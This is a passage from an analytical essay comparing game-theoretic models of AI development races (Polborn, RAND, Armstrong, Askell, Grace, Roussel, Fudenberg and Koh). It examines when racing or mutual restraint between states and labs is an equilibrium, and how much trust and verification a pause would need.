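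*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) suggests that the prize may not need to be large for racing to be stable. Each player in the model decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. The loosest choice alone determines the risk of catastrophe, and looser restrictions also make a player stronger in the contest that follows. It is always an equilibrium for every player to drop all restrictions. If one rival has already done so, a cautious player gives up its chance of winning without reducing the risk, much as the shared cost dropped out of the RAND comparison against an accelerating rival.

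Whether racing is the only equilibrium depends on how decisive an advantage is. Polborn raises each player's strength to a power α and sets its chance of winning equal to its share of the total. A player who is 10% stronger than its one rival has odds of about 1.3 to 1 at α = 3, and about 17 to 1 at α = 30. Suppose that in both cases the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and the risk rises in proportion to looseness, up to a maximum of 30%. By Polborn's formula, two players at α = 3 can hold the risk down to 6.7% in equilibrium. At α = 30, each would gain by going further until the risk reached 41.7%, which is above the maximum, so they end up with no restraint.

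Polborn also finds that only the player who values winning most determines which levels of restraint are equilibria. A more cautious rival doesn't make the outcome safer, because the rival does better by matching the eager player's choice than by falling behind.

These models disagree about how the number of competitors affects the race. In Polborn's model, two is the worst number as long as the prize is no larger than the loss. With more rivals, a small step forward is less likely to decide the contest, while the player's own destruction is just as bad. In the example with α = 3, five players could hold the risk at 4.5%. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that more labs make each lab race harder. He assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the whole industry's hazard at a given research effort, so each lab adds less hazard when there are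 more labs. We therefore can't tell from the theory alone whether merging a crowded field into two large projects would reduce the pressure to race.

Gan also tries to separate two reasons for labs to hurry: the contest for the prize, and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. In his illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. Averaging over both orders of removing the two causes attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

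Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs put half their computing power into research, so these percentages don't measure how labs respond to competition. The contest has to explain whatever the other motives can't. The result is more useful for inferring labs' motives from their behavior. If labs are rational and do race this fast, something like a strong contest for first place must be driving them.

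### Breakout and the decisive prize

The best-known argument that governments couldn't get out of the race comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disagrees with him, quotes the passage at length. In that passage, he argues that governments that believed in AGI enough to take its dangers seriously would also realise that economic and military predominance was at stake. A country that fell months behind might never catch up. If the race was close, each side would be tempted to break out of an agreement and rush to superintelligence, and would fear that the other was about to. He concludes that any arms-control equilibrium "seems extremely unstable", at least in the early phase around superintelligence.

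As governments learn how powerful AI could be, both the shared cost c and the value of being first could rise. Governments may therefore not become as cautious as supporters of restraint often expect. In the RAND game, the boundary between restraint and racing is K/c, where K is the increase in expected prize a country gets by accelerating alone. If K and c both double, the boundary stays at 0.8 and restraint is no easier to reach.

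The word "unstable" covers two different claims, however. If a country would gain by breaking out even when its rival keeps the agreement, then mutual restraint isn't an equilibrium, and racing is the only stable outcome. If countries would break out only because they fear that the other will, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, though it may have a small basin of attraction. Aschenbrenner mentions both the incentive to break out and the fear that a rival will.

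The same essay quotes Hunter Ash, who in 2026 gave a further reason why the threat of retaliation might not help. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, so it can still strike back if attacked. But if building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash therefore thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. That threshold depends on how bad doom is compared with winning, and the essay argues in reply that the game becomes a stag hunt when the risk is high enough.

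Rivalry can strengthen the case for racing. Suppose each country in the RAND game values its own payoff plus λ times its lead over its rival, where λ measures how much the lead matters to it. Abraham and colleagues' model doesn't include this term. At c = 20, a country that accelerates alone gets 56 and leads by 32, for a total value of 56 + 32λ. Under mutual Baseline it has no lead and gets 60. Once λ is above one eighth, accelerating is dominant and mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. The shared cost falls equally on both countries and doesn't affect the lead, so a country that cared only about its lead would race no matter how large that cost was.

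But such a country would regard the destruction of both sides as a draw. Some officials may see a recession that way, but probably few would see extinction that way. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a lot depends on how bad disaster is compared with losing. With a lead of 0.08, the leader's safety level is 0.08 if losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) and 0.8 if losing is a tenth as bad (e = 0.1).

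People in charge of dangerous projects have shown both caution and a willingness to accept risk. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who was told that a bomb might set off fusion in the oceans. Compton wrote that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity. Yet the project went ahead after a calculation put the risk just below his limit of about three in a million, though Polborn dismisses such precision as fantasy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that future officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

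The other disputed assumption is that first place would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge it and conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that competition in military AI has no end point, that knowledge about AI quickly leaks to competitors, and that AI products show few of the network effects that would let the first company keep its market. If so, the runner-up's payoff is closer to the winner's, and there is less to gain from racing.

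Leaks can also make the race more dangerous. They lower e by reducing the value of winning, but they also lower Δ by bringing the trailing team closer. Since the leader's safety level is Δ/e, it falls if Δ shrinks by a larger proportion than e. The critique is more convincing for ordinary AI products than for Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which AI systems speed up their own development so much that a rival has no time to copy them. His argument assumes that a lead of a few months could become permanent in this way, which is still an open question.

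Being first can also have disadvantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience. Waiting for this reason makes sense only if the first mover's mistakes are survivable and its lead isn't permanent.

### One choice and no way out

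Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race is static, so it leaves out what developers can observe and how they might coordinate over time. Fudenberg and Koh describe Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model as an enriched version of the same static game. The developers in these two models don't settle into the race by watching each other and responding.

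The outcome can change if one company is able to move first. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that could credibly commit to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, possibly leaving everyone better off. The commitment would reduce the competitive pressure but not remove it.

Armstrong and colleagues don't let a team decline to build. Suppose that before anyone chooses a safety level, either team can withdraw publicly and for good. A team left on its own has no reason to cut corners, so it chooses full safety. In the small-lead example with e = 0.8, the payoffs become:

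| | Leader's payoff | Trailing team's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Trailing team withdraws | 1 | 0.2 |
| Leader withdraws | 0.2 | 1 |

The trailing team does ten times better by withdrawing than by racing, and even the leader would rather withdraw than have both teams race. Each would prefer the *other* to withdraw, so they might still fail to agree, but racing together is no longer an equilibrium. Nor is it an equilibrium with the large lead, where the trailing team gets 0.15 by racing and 0.2 by withdrawing. The trailing team gains nothing by withdrawing if the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions anyway, or if e = 1, because a rival's safe success is then worth as little to it as a disaster.

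This depends on the leader being able to trust that the trailing team has withdrawn. If the trailing team could continue in secret, the leader would have to keep its precautions low, and withdrawing would achieve nothing. Aschenbrenner's claim that breakout is easy implies that great powers cannot withdraw in a way their rivals can trust.

Roussel and colleagues include a pause as an action, but it is a slower, fully safe choice rather than a permanent exit. Racing in their model means accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe (a safety level of 0.85). Both countries racing is still the only stable outcome in what they call the Preemption world, where fear of the rival's first-mover advantage outweighs the harm from a catastrophe. This is most likely when the countries are nearly level. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. The range of conditions under which both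 must race also shrinks as the winner's advantage gets smaller.

Making moves visible wouldn't prevent racing in every game. In RAND's low-cost case, a country that saw its rival commit to Baseline would still accelerate, because its payoff would be 66 instead of 60. For racing to be the only stable outcome, a developer must do better by racing against a restrained rival than by holding back too, even after it counts the extra danger to itself. The prize needn't be larger than the catastrophe, as Polborn's example shows. The winner also needn't take the whole prize, and there needn't be many competitors. But a small lead must be very valuable, and the rival must be unable to respond in time. If the rival could respond, a developer might decide against breaking out because it expected to set off a race it could have avoided.

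## The view that mutual restraint is stable too

Several writers doubt that a developer would gain by racing against a rival that holds back. If building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) might kill everyone, including the winner, a country that trusted its rival to hold back would rather hold back too. Mutual restraint would then be an equilibrium alongside mutual racing, and the race would be a stag hunt. Whether this holds depends on how dangerous AI would be and how much each side trusts the other.

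### Earlier versions of the argument

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, looked at AI companies and not states. In their account, a company should cooperate on safety if doing so has a higher expected payoff than defecting, given the probability p it assigns to its rival cooperating. Let E be what a player loses by holding back, instead of racing too, when its rival races. Let G be what it loses by racing, instead of holding back too, when its rival holds back. Their condition then becomes

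p > E/(E + G).

In the RAND game with c = 20, E is 16 and G is 4, so p must exceed 0.8, the same boundary as before.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other more, gain more from mutual cooperation, lose less if they cooperate alone, gain less by exploiting a cautious rival, or lose more if everybody defects. Each raises p or lowers the right-hand side. They add that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true. A policymaker who mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma may therefore dismiss measures that would have been enough.

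Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes the probability of doom explicit in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace describes two players who each own ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a player that builds alone takes everything the other has. This is an ordinary arms race, and building is the dominant strategy. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. A lone builder now expects to lose one unit, while neither player loses anything if neither builds. But if one player builds, the other expects to lose six units by building too and ten by holding back. Each player therefore does best by doing what the other does.

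Grace chose a 50% chance of doom for illustration. With her other numbers fixed, building is dominant if that chance is below 45%, and not building is dominant if it is above 90%. At 50% the game is barely a stag hunt, with E = 4 and G = 1, so a player should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what developers are doing from what is in their interest. Cities that race to drag wooden horses through their gates don't necessarily benefit from having one. This is a fair point, and it applies even to well-informed players, who also race in a stag hunt when trust is low. We therefore can't tell which game companies and states are in just from seeing them race.

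Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the game a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Whoever controlled such a system could overpower their own country's institutions.

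They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still enable cooperation, because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (This is the reading of their table that fits their description. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, restraint is dominant and there is no dilemma.) E is therefore 1 and G is 8, so a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so.

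The required trust is very low. It depends on how much a state would lose by breaking out of mutual restraint, compared with what it would lose by being the only one to hold back, and not on the gap between the two equilibria. If racing alone were worth 9.5 instead of 2, that gap would stay the same, but the required trust would rise from 11% to 67%.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the United States builds superintelligence despite a 10% chance of losing control, because it sees a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise and regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. On these numbers, the United States would hold back only if it put the chance of Chinese development below 10%, so verification would have to be rather good. If the risks of war and the collapse of domestic institutions raised the total danger of building to 40%, the United States would hold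 back as long as it put the chance of Chinese development below 40%. But leaders who expected to control the system themselves might not count the concentration of power as a danger.

### The doom threshold

The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* derives a general threshold for when mutual pausing is stable. Winning the race with a safe AI is worth W, and losing to a rival with a safe AI costs W. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, in which case doom costs both sides D. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. One side's expected payoffs are then:

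| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| Race | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

Mutual pausing is an equilibrium if racing alone isn't worth more than 0:

(1 − q)W ≤ qD, or q ≥ W/(W + D).

The chance of doom needed for deterrence is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Hunter Ash claims that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, but that can be true only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

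Mutual racing remains an equilibrium for any q below 1. A side that pauses while its rival races faces the same chance of doom and gives up its chance of winning, so it does worse by (1 − q)W.

How large D is compared with W depends on values, and decision-makers could reasonably disagree about it. A commenter on the essay points out that someone who cared about filling the universe with their own values might see the gain from winning as larger than the loss from doom. The commenter adds that fast progress might let an individual leader live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. The author replies that government decision-makers mostly don't take life extension into account, but heads of AI companies might.

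According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk isn't zero, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". The essay concludes that, by the lab heads' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. That seems hasty, because political leaders would have to agree to a treaty, and their estimates may be quite different. Also, if D is 9W, an estimate of exactly 10% makes mutual pausing an equilibrium only in the weakest sense, because a side with any doubt that its rival will pause would do better to race.

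### How much trust a pause requires

The essay says that verification and assurance are the hard part of an agreement, but it doesn't calculate how much assurance each side needs. This can be added using the condition from Askell and colleagues. In the essay's game, E = (1 − q)W and G = qD − (1 − q)W, so pausing is a best response if the rival pauses with probability

p ≥ (1 − q)W/(qD).

This has the same form as the boundary K/c in the RAND game. The numerator is how much racing adds to a side's expected prize, and the denominator is the expected loss from the danger.

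| Chance of losing control (q) | Trust needed if D = W | Trust needed if D = 9W | Trust needed if D = 99W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | pausing is not an equilibrium | pausing is not an equilibrium | 0.19 |
| 10% | pausing is not an equilibrium | 1 | 0.09 |
| 15% | pausing is not an equilibrium | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 20% | pausing is not an equilibrium | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

At q = 15% and D = 9W, well above the threshold, a side should still race if it thinks its rival is equally likely to race or pause. Pausing becomes risk-dominant only when q exceeds about 18%. So between 10% and 18%, an agreement to pause could be stable once both sides believed in it, but two sides that knew nothing about each other would race.

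The trust required for pausing also depends on how bad it is to lose. The essay is right that this doesn't affect whether mutual pausing is an equilibrium, since nobody loses if neither side races. But a side that pauses alone risks losing. Suppose that losing to a safe rival is as bad as doom, a loss of 9W, while winning is still worth W. At q = 15%, the required trust then rises from 0.63 to 0.89. So Ash's fear of being "screwed" if the other side wins makes the basin of restraint much smaller without turning the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

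This can be translated into a standard for inspections. Suppose each side gives its rival an even chance of pausing before inspections begin, and inspections sometimes catch a side that is racing but never accuse one that isn't. If inspectors find nothing, each side becomes more confident that its rival has paused. Inspections need to catch a racing side only 41% of the time to raise that confidence to 0.63, but 88% of the time to raise it to 0.89. This supports the claim that verification needn't be perfect, at least for governments that don't see defeat as nearly as bad as extinction.

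Katzke and Futerman think inspections could prove compliance without endangering the country being inspected. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst for technologies that are spread throughout an economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. AI in general fits that description, so a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need exceptionally large data centres, which other countries could see without entering them.

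Data centres are visible from above, but it is harder to tell what their owners are training there. Companies also use very large data centres for commercial models, and the same chips could serve either purpose. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a treaty harder to verify.

### Whether one side's caution reduces the danger

In the essay's game, as in the RAND game, a side that holds back alone doesn't make anyone safer. This follows from the essay's assumption that the first superintelligence can stop any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter.

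The essay's author says in the comments that mutual pausing could be the only equilibrium if the loser's AI could also cause doom. Suppose, for example, that both AIs get built if both sides race, that each fails independently with probability q, and that either failure is enough for doom. Holding back then removes one source of danger. With D = 9W, it becomes the best response even to a racing rival once q exceeds 11%. The game is a stag hunt only between 10% and 11%, and above that it is no longer a dilemma. This assumption about failures is the opposite extreme from the essay's, and the truth may lie in between.

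Caution can also help if safety research spreads. In one of Grace's models, a rival invests only in speed, and unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the other player invests fully in safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to zero, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival. Full investment in safety is still that player's best choice, even though the rival would make somewhat worse use of a safe AI. Grace admits that the model has many flaws. It shows only that a racing rival isn't always a reason to race, and the result depends on the rival being able and willing to use the research.

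### Four cases when one country is ahead

In the games so far, the two sides are equals. Roussel and colleagues give one country a lead in capability and ask when each would pause. In their model, winning safely is worth 1, and the runner-up in a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is how bad losing control would be, measured against the value of winning safely. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A country that pauses is slower but fully safe, and it can still win.

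These quantities determine which of four cases the countries are in. In *preemption*, both race. In *trust*, each would pause if it expected the other to pause, but would race if it expected the other to race. In *harmony*, both pause. In *subversion*, the leader pauses while the laggard races.

When W = 1, the runner-up gets nothing. Roussel and colleagues represent uncertainty with a parameter σ. If two countries are equally matched and σ = 0.1, a country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) if it races and 0.5 if it pauses, so it pauses if C is above about 1.6. If its rival races, it pauses only if C is above about 8.9. Between these values, the countries are in the trust case, and the required trust falls quickly, from 79% at C = 2 to 20% at C = 5.

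The table shows the model's results for different leads, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The left column gives the leader's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice.

| Leader's chance | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
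| 95% | never | never | C below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Harmony is possible here, unlike in the essay's game with q below 1, because pausing reduces the danger even if the rival is racing. The pausing country might still win, and it would then build a safe AI.

A larger lead makes the leader more cautious and the laggard more reckless. If both pause, the leader has an 88% chance of winning and the laggard 12%. The leader therefore has little reason to risk an accident by racing, but the laggard can raise its chance to 38% if it alone races. At C = 2, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing. The leader knows the laggard will race but still pauses, because it expects 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing too. The risk of losing control is then 5.7%, compared with 15% if both raced.

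More trust wouldn't help in this case, because the laggard races even if it is certain that the leader will pause. The leader's pause gives it an opportunity. The laggard prefers this outcome to mutual pausing, so the outcome isn't Pareto-inferior, and a proposal for both to pause would need to offer the laggard something. In the example with C = 2, the laggard would pause if the runner-up in a safe race could count on about 35% of what the winner gets. A credible promise to share the benefits could do more than inspections, although the laggard would have to believe that a country with superintelligence would keep that promise.

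The United States and China may not fit this pattern. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They quote President Trump as insisting that the United States is ahead and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If both descriptions are right, the leader is keener to race than the laggard. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader with an 88% chance of winning would rather pause if its rival did, even if C were zero, because racing's 15% chance of spoiling its own victory outweighs the extra speed. American leaders who want to race may think their lead is smaller, the risk from racing is far below 15%, or China is secretly racing too.

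The size of each case also depends on σ. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the boundaries for equal countries from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, so pausing becomes rational at much lower costs. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But one country always wins in their formulas, so σ seems to measure how much the winner depends on luck. Luck makes a small gain in speed less decisive, which weakens the incentive to race.

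### What leaders believe

These thresholds depend on what each government believes about the danger, rather than on the true danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite warnings by leading researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks by 28 countries, and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence suggests that concern has spread, but it doesn't show how a head of government would weigh a catastrophe against falling behind a rival. The Trump administration has said it wants to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, which suggests that it thinks the danger is low, places a high value on winning, or both.

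If leaders put the chance of losing control at 2%, for instance, they meet the essay's threshold only if they regard doom as at least 49 times as bad as winning is good. Many people would say extinction is worse than that, but a government could agree and still treat a 2% estimate as too speculative to act on.

A cautious government must also consider what its rival believes. Askell and colleagues note that companies that underestimate the risk make cooperation harder even for cautious companies, which expect to be exploited. In the essay's game, suppose one government believes that q is 15% and D is 9W, but sees a 40% chance that its rival puts q below 10%. A rival with that belief would race whatever it expected the other government to do. The cautious government can therefore be at most 60% confident that its rival will pause. It needs 63% confidence to pause itself, so it races. If its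 rival is equally cautious and has the same doubts, both race, although both would have paused if each had known what the other believed.

Shared evidence about the danger could therefore matter as much as the danger itself. A discovery that both governments accepted, and knew the other had accepted, would raise their estimates of q and remove some of the doubt about each other's plans. Secret evidence would raise a government's estimate of q without removing that doubt. A government that privately learned that q was 17% instead of 15% would still need to be 54% sure that its rival would pause. If it thought there was still a 40% chance that the rival was dismissive, it could pause only if it was at least 90% sure that a cautious rival would do the same.

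## Restraint in a race that unfolds over time

Most of the games so far give each player a single choice. Real developers choose repeatedly, and each can see at least part of what the others have done. A country tempted to break out must consider how its rival will respond. The expected response can make restraint stable even in games where players who chose only once would race.

### Grim trigger and the folk theorem

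Suppose two countries play the RAND game with c = 10 over and over and collect the payoffs every round. Played once, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now let both follow grim trigger, a strategy of restraint that turns to permanent racing after any breach by the rival. While restraint lasts, each gets 60 a round. A country that accelerates gets 66 in that round and 50 in every later one, so it gains 6 once and then loses 10 a round for good. If a country values each round's payoff at δ times that of the round before, keeping to Baseline is at least as good if

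60 ≥ (1 − δ) × 66 + δ × 50, or δ ≥ 0.375.

The threat works only if a country would want to carry it out. Here it would, because accelerating is the best response to a rival that will accelerate forever. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each player's strategy is a best response after every possible history, including those that arise only when somebody has deviated, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

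The folk theorem generalises the example. If a game continues indefinitely and the players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more, on average, than it could secure against hostile rivals. Abraham and colleagues cite a 1986 version by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin. The theorem shows that restraint is possible but not that it is likely, because the same game also has equilibria in which both countries race from the start.

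The theorem also assumes that the countries don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, neither can be punished after that round, so both accelerate in it. Restraint in the second-to-last round therefore earns no reward, so both accelerate in that round too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. By this reasoning, known as backward induction, the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds is to race in all of them.

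### RAND's many-round game

In a second model, Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as the last round of the race, which comes at an unknown time. In each round, each country chooses Baseline or Accelerated. With probability p, AGI does not arrive and the race continues. Otherwise it arrives, and the countries get the one-shot game's payoffs for their choices in that round. Until AGI arrives, they earn returns each round from ordinary AI progress: C each if both choose Baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

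Under grim trigger, a country that breaks out has better odds of being first only if AGI arrives in that very round. If it doesn't, the rival accelerates too, the odds are even again, and both countries will bear the shared cost whenever AGI comes. Writing K for (0.5 − x)(A − B) as before, Abraham and colleagues' condition for restraint to last becomes

c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)K + p(F − D).

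Without interim returns, this condition is c > (1 − p)K. When countries choose once, or commit to one action until AGI arrives, mutual Baseline requires c > K, which fails when c is 10 and K is 16. With grim trigger, mutual Baseline can hold if AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving in any one round, which means p must be above 0.375. The threshold for δ in the repeated game is the same, because p, the chance that the race continues, now plays the role that patience played there.

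A round in this model is best understood as the time a rival needs to notice a breakout and respond. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving within that time, restraint could last with a shared cost as low as 0.8. The model probably makes early agreements look easier than they are, because it assumes that accelerating doesn't bring AGI any closer. A real breakout would presumably raise the chance that AGI arrives before the rival can respond.

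Abraham and colleagues also list as a limitation that they hold p, the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, constant. Suppose instead that both countries know p will rise above 62.5% and stay there. From then on, the threat no longer deters anyone and both accelerate. In the round before, the threat of future racing doesn't deter them either, because both will race anyway, so they accelerate then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. If c is 20, restraint doesn't collapse this way, because mutual Baseline would be an equilibrium even if AGI were certain to arrive at once. Grim trigger therefore adds most when AGI is far off, while countries close to AGI will hold back only if they fear the catastrophe itself enough.

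Interim returns can change the result too. Abraham and colleagues find that long-term cooperation is possible when p is high enough, as long as C is greater than D. If p is 0.9 but C is less than D, with C, D and F at 1, 2 and 3, permanent restraint is worth 69 to each country, while breaking out and being punished is worth 70.5. These returns are small compared with the prize of 100, but they accumulate over a long wait. It isn't obvious that C is greater than D in reality. It would be if two countries racing for the same customers spent more than they gained, but faster progress might also enlarge the market for both.

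### Stopping for good

In these models, the shared harm occurs only when AGI arrives. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a disaster can happen while firms are still developing the technology. Two firms develop at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The hazard is the rate at which a disaster arrives, given that none has happened yet, and it rises as the leading technology advances. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

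A firm gains from developing for another moment as long as its profits would grow, in proportional terms, faster than the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm can see at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop if it believed that its rival had just frozen its own technology. Past that point, either firm can end the race by stopping, because the other will see it stop and prefer to stop too, so neither has to fear being the only one to hold back.

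Perfect visibility stops the firms from racing forever, but rivalry can still push them dangerously far. In one numerical example, the firms compete for shares of a growing market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. Without rivalry, they would stop at time 1.0, by which point the chance of disaster is 22%. With moderate rivalry, the race ends between times 1.9 and 3.5 according to the formulas, and the chance of disaster rises to between 44% and 78%.

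### Racing and pacing against a safety threshold

A temporary pause in AI development might be useful mainly because it gives safety research time to catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after AI executives called for the industry to pace frontier development, models this possibility. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

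There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a shared hazard that stays the same or grows as that firm moves further past the threshold. Pausing would remove the hazard in *Racing to Ruin*, but here firms that pause above the threshold remain in danger until safety catches up with what they have already built.

Before a disaster, firm i earns profits at the rate

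exp(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_i is its own capability, A_j is its rival's, and α is greater than β. Its own progress therefore raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and equal progress by both raises them at rate α − β. Firms discount future profits at rate r. A disaster costs them only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

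They concentrate on Markov perfect equilibria, in which a firm's speed depends only on the current state (the two capabilities and the threshold) and neither firm can gain by changing its strategy from any state. They compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which tied firms advance along the threshold at speed g. Under pacing, if one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader plays its best response.

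Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, λ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. There are three regions:

| Effective hazard λ | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | an equilibrium | cannot last from a tie on the threshold |
| Between the two cutoffs | an equilibrium | an equilibrium |
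| Above (1 − g)α | not an equilibrium | an equilibrium |

At the cutoffs themselves, both patterns are equilibria.

For a worked case, take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and let the hazard be the same at any distance above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0. If both firms pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) with no risk, so as a multiple of its initial profit rate each firm gets

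1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40.

If both race, profits grow at the full rate α − β but the hazard applies throughout, and each gets

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

The last column of the next table gives the payoff of a firm on the threshold with a small lead of 0.1 over a rival that always races. The leader slows to the threshold's speed until the rival catches up, then races again.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows alone |
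|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.389 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.322 |

At a hazard of 0.3, each firm does better in a race than under joint pacing. Either firm can start that race whatever the other does, so pacing can't last. The firms have not failed to coordinate, although the public might have reason to regret the result. If the hazard stays constant, perpetual racing is certain to end in disaster eventually, but a firm that discounts the future this heavily gives little weight to profits that far ahead.

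At 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing alone against a rival that always races. If they are tied, slowing alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival sets the frontier. A firm with a lead can keep the frontier safe for a while by slowing, but it gets 0.340 that way, compared with 0.345 from racing. At 1.2, the temporary safety is worth more than the lead, so a leader would slow down even against a rival certain to race past it. Racing in every state is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

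In the pacing equilibrium, a leader must let its rival catch up. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that is 0.1 ahead is willing to do this, since it gets 0.370 by holding to the threshold until the firms are level and then pacing with its rival. But its payoff falls as its lead grows, because it must wait longer for the rival. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, a leader more than 0.29 ahead prefers to race forever, so in the middle region of this example, pacing works only when the firms are nearly equal.

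Restraint can also come too late. If tied firms at a hazard of 0.9 are already past the threshold, they pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time, during which the chance of disaster is about 11%. If it would take longer, they give up on safety and race. In the same equilibrium, then, firms that would never leave the threshold together might never return to it once they are past it.

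### Safety progress and patience

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder. In the worked case at a hazard of 0.3, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. The value of joint pacing rises to 0.455, which now exceeds the 0.435 from racing. If g rises to 0.9, the upper cutoff drops to 0.2 and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Safety research helps mostly by letting the firms grow faster while staying safe, so they give up less by pacing.

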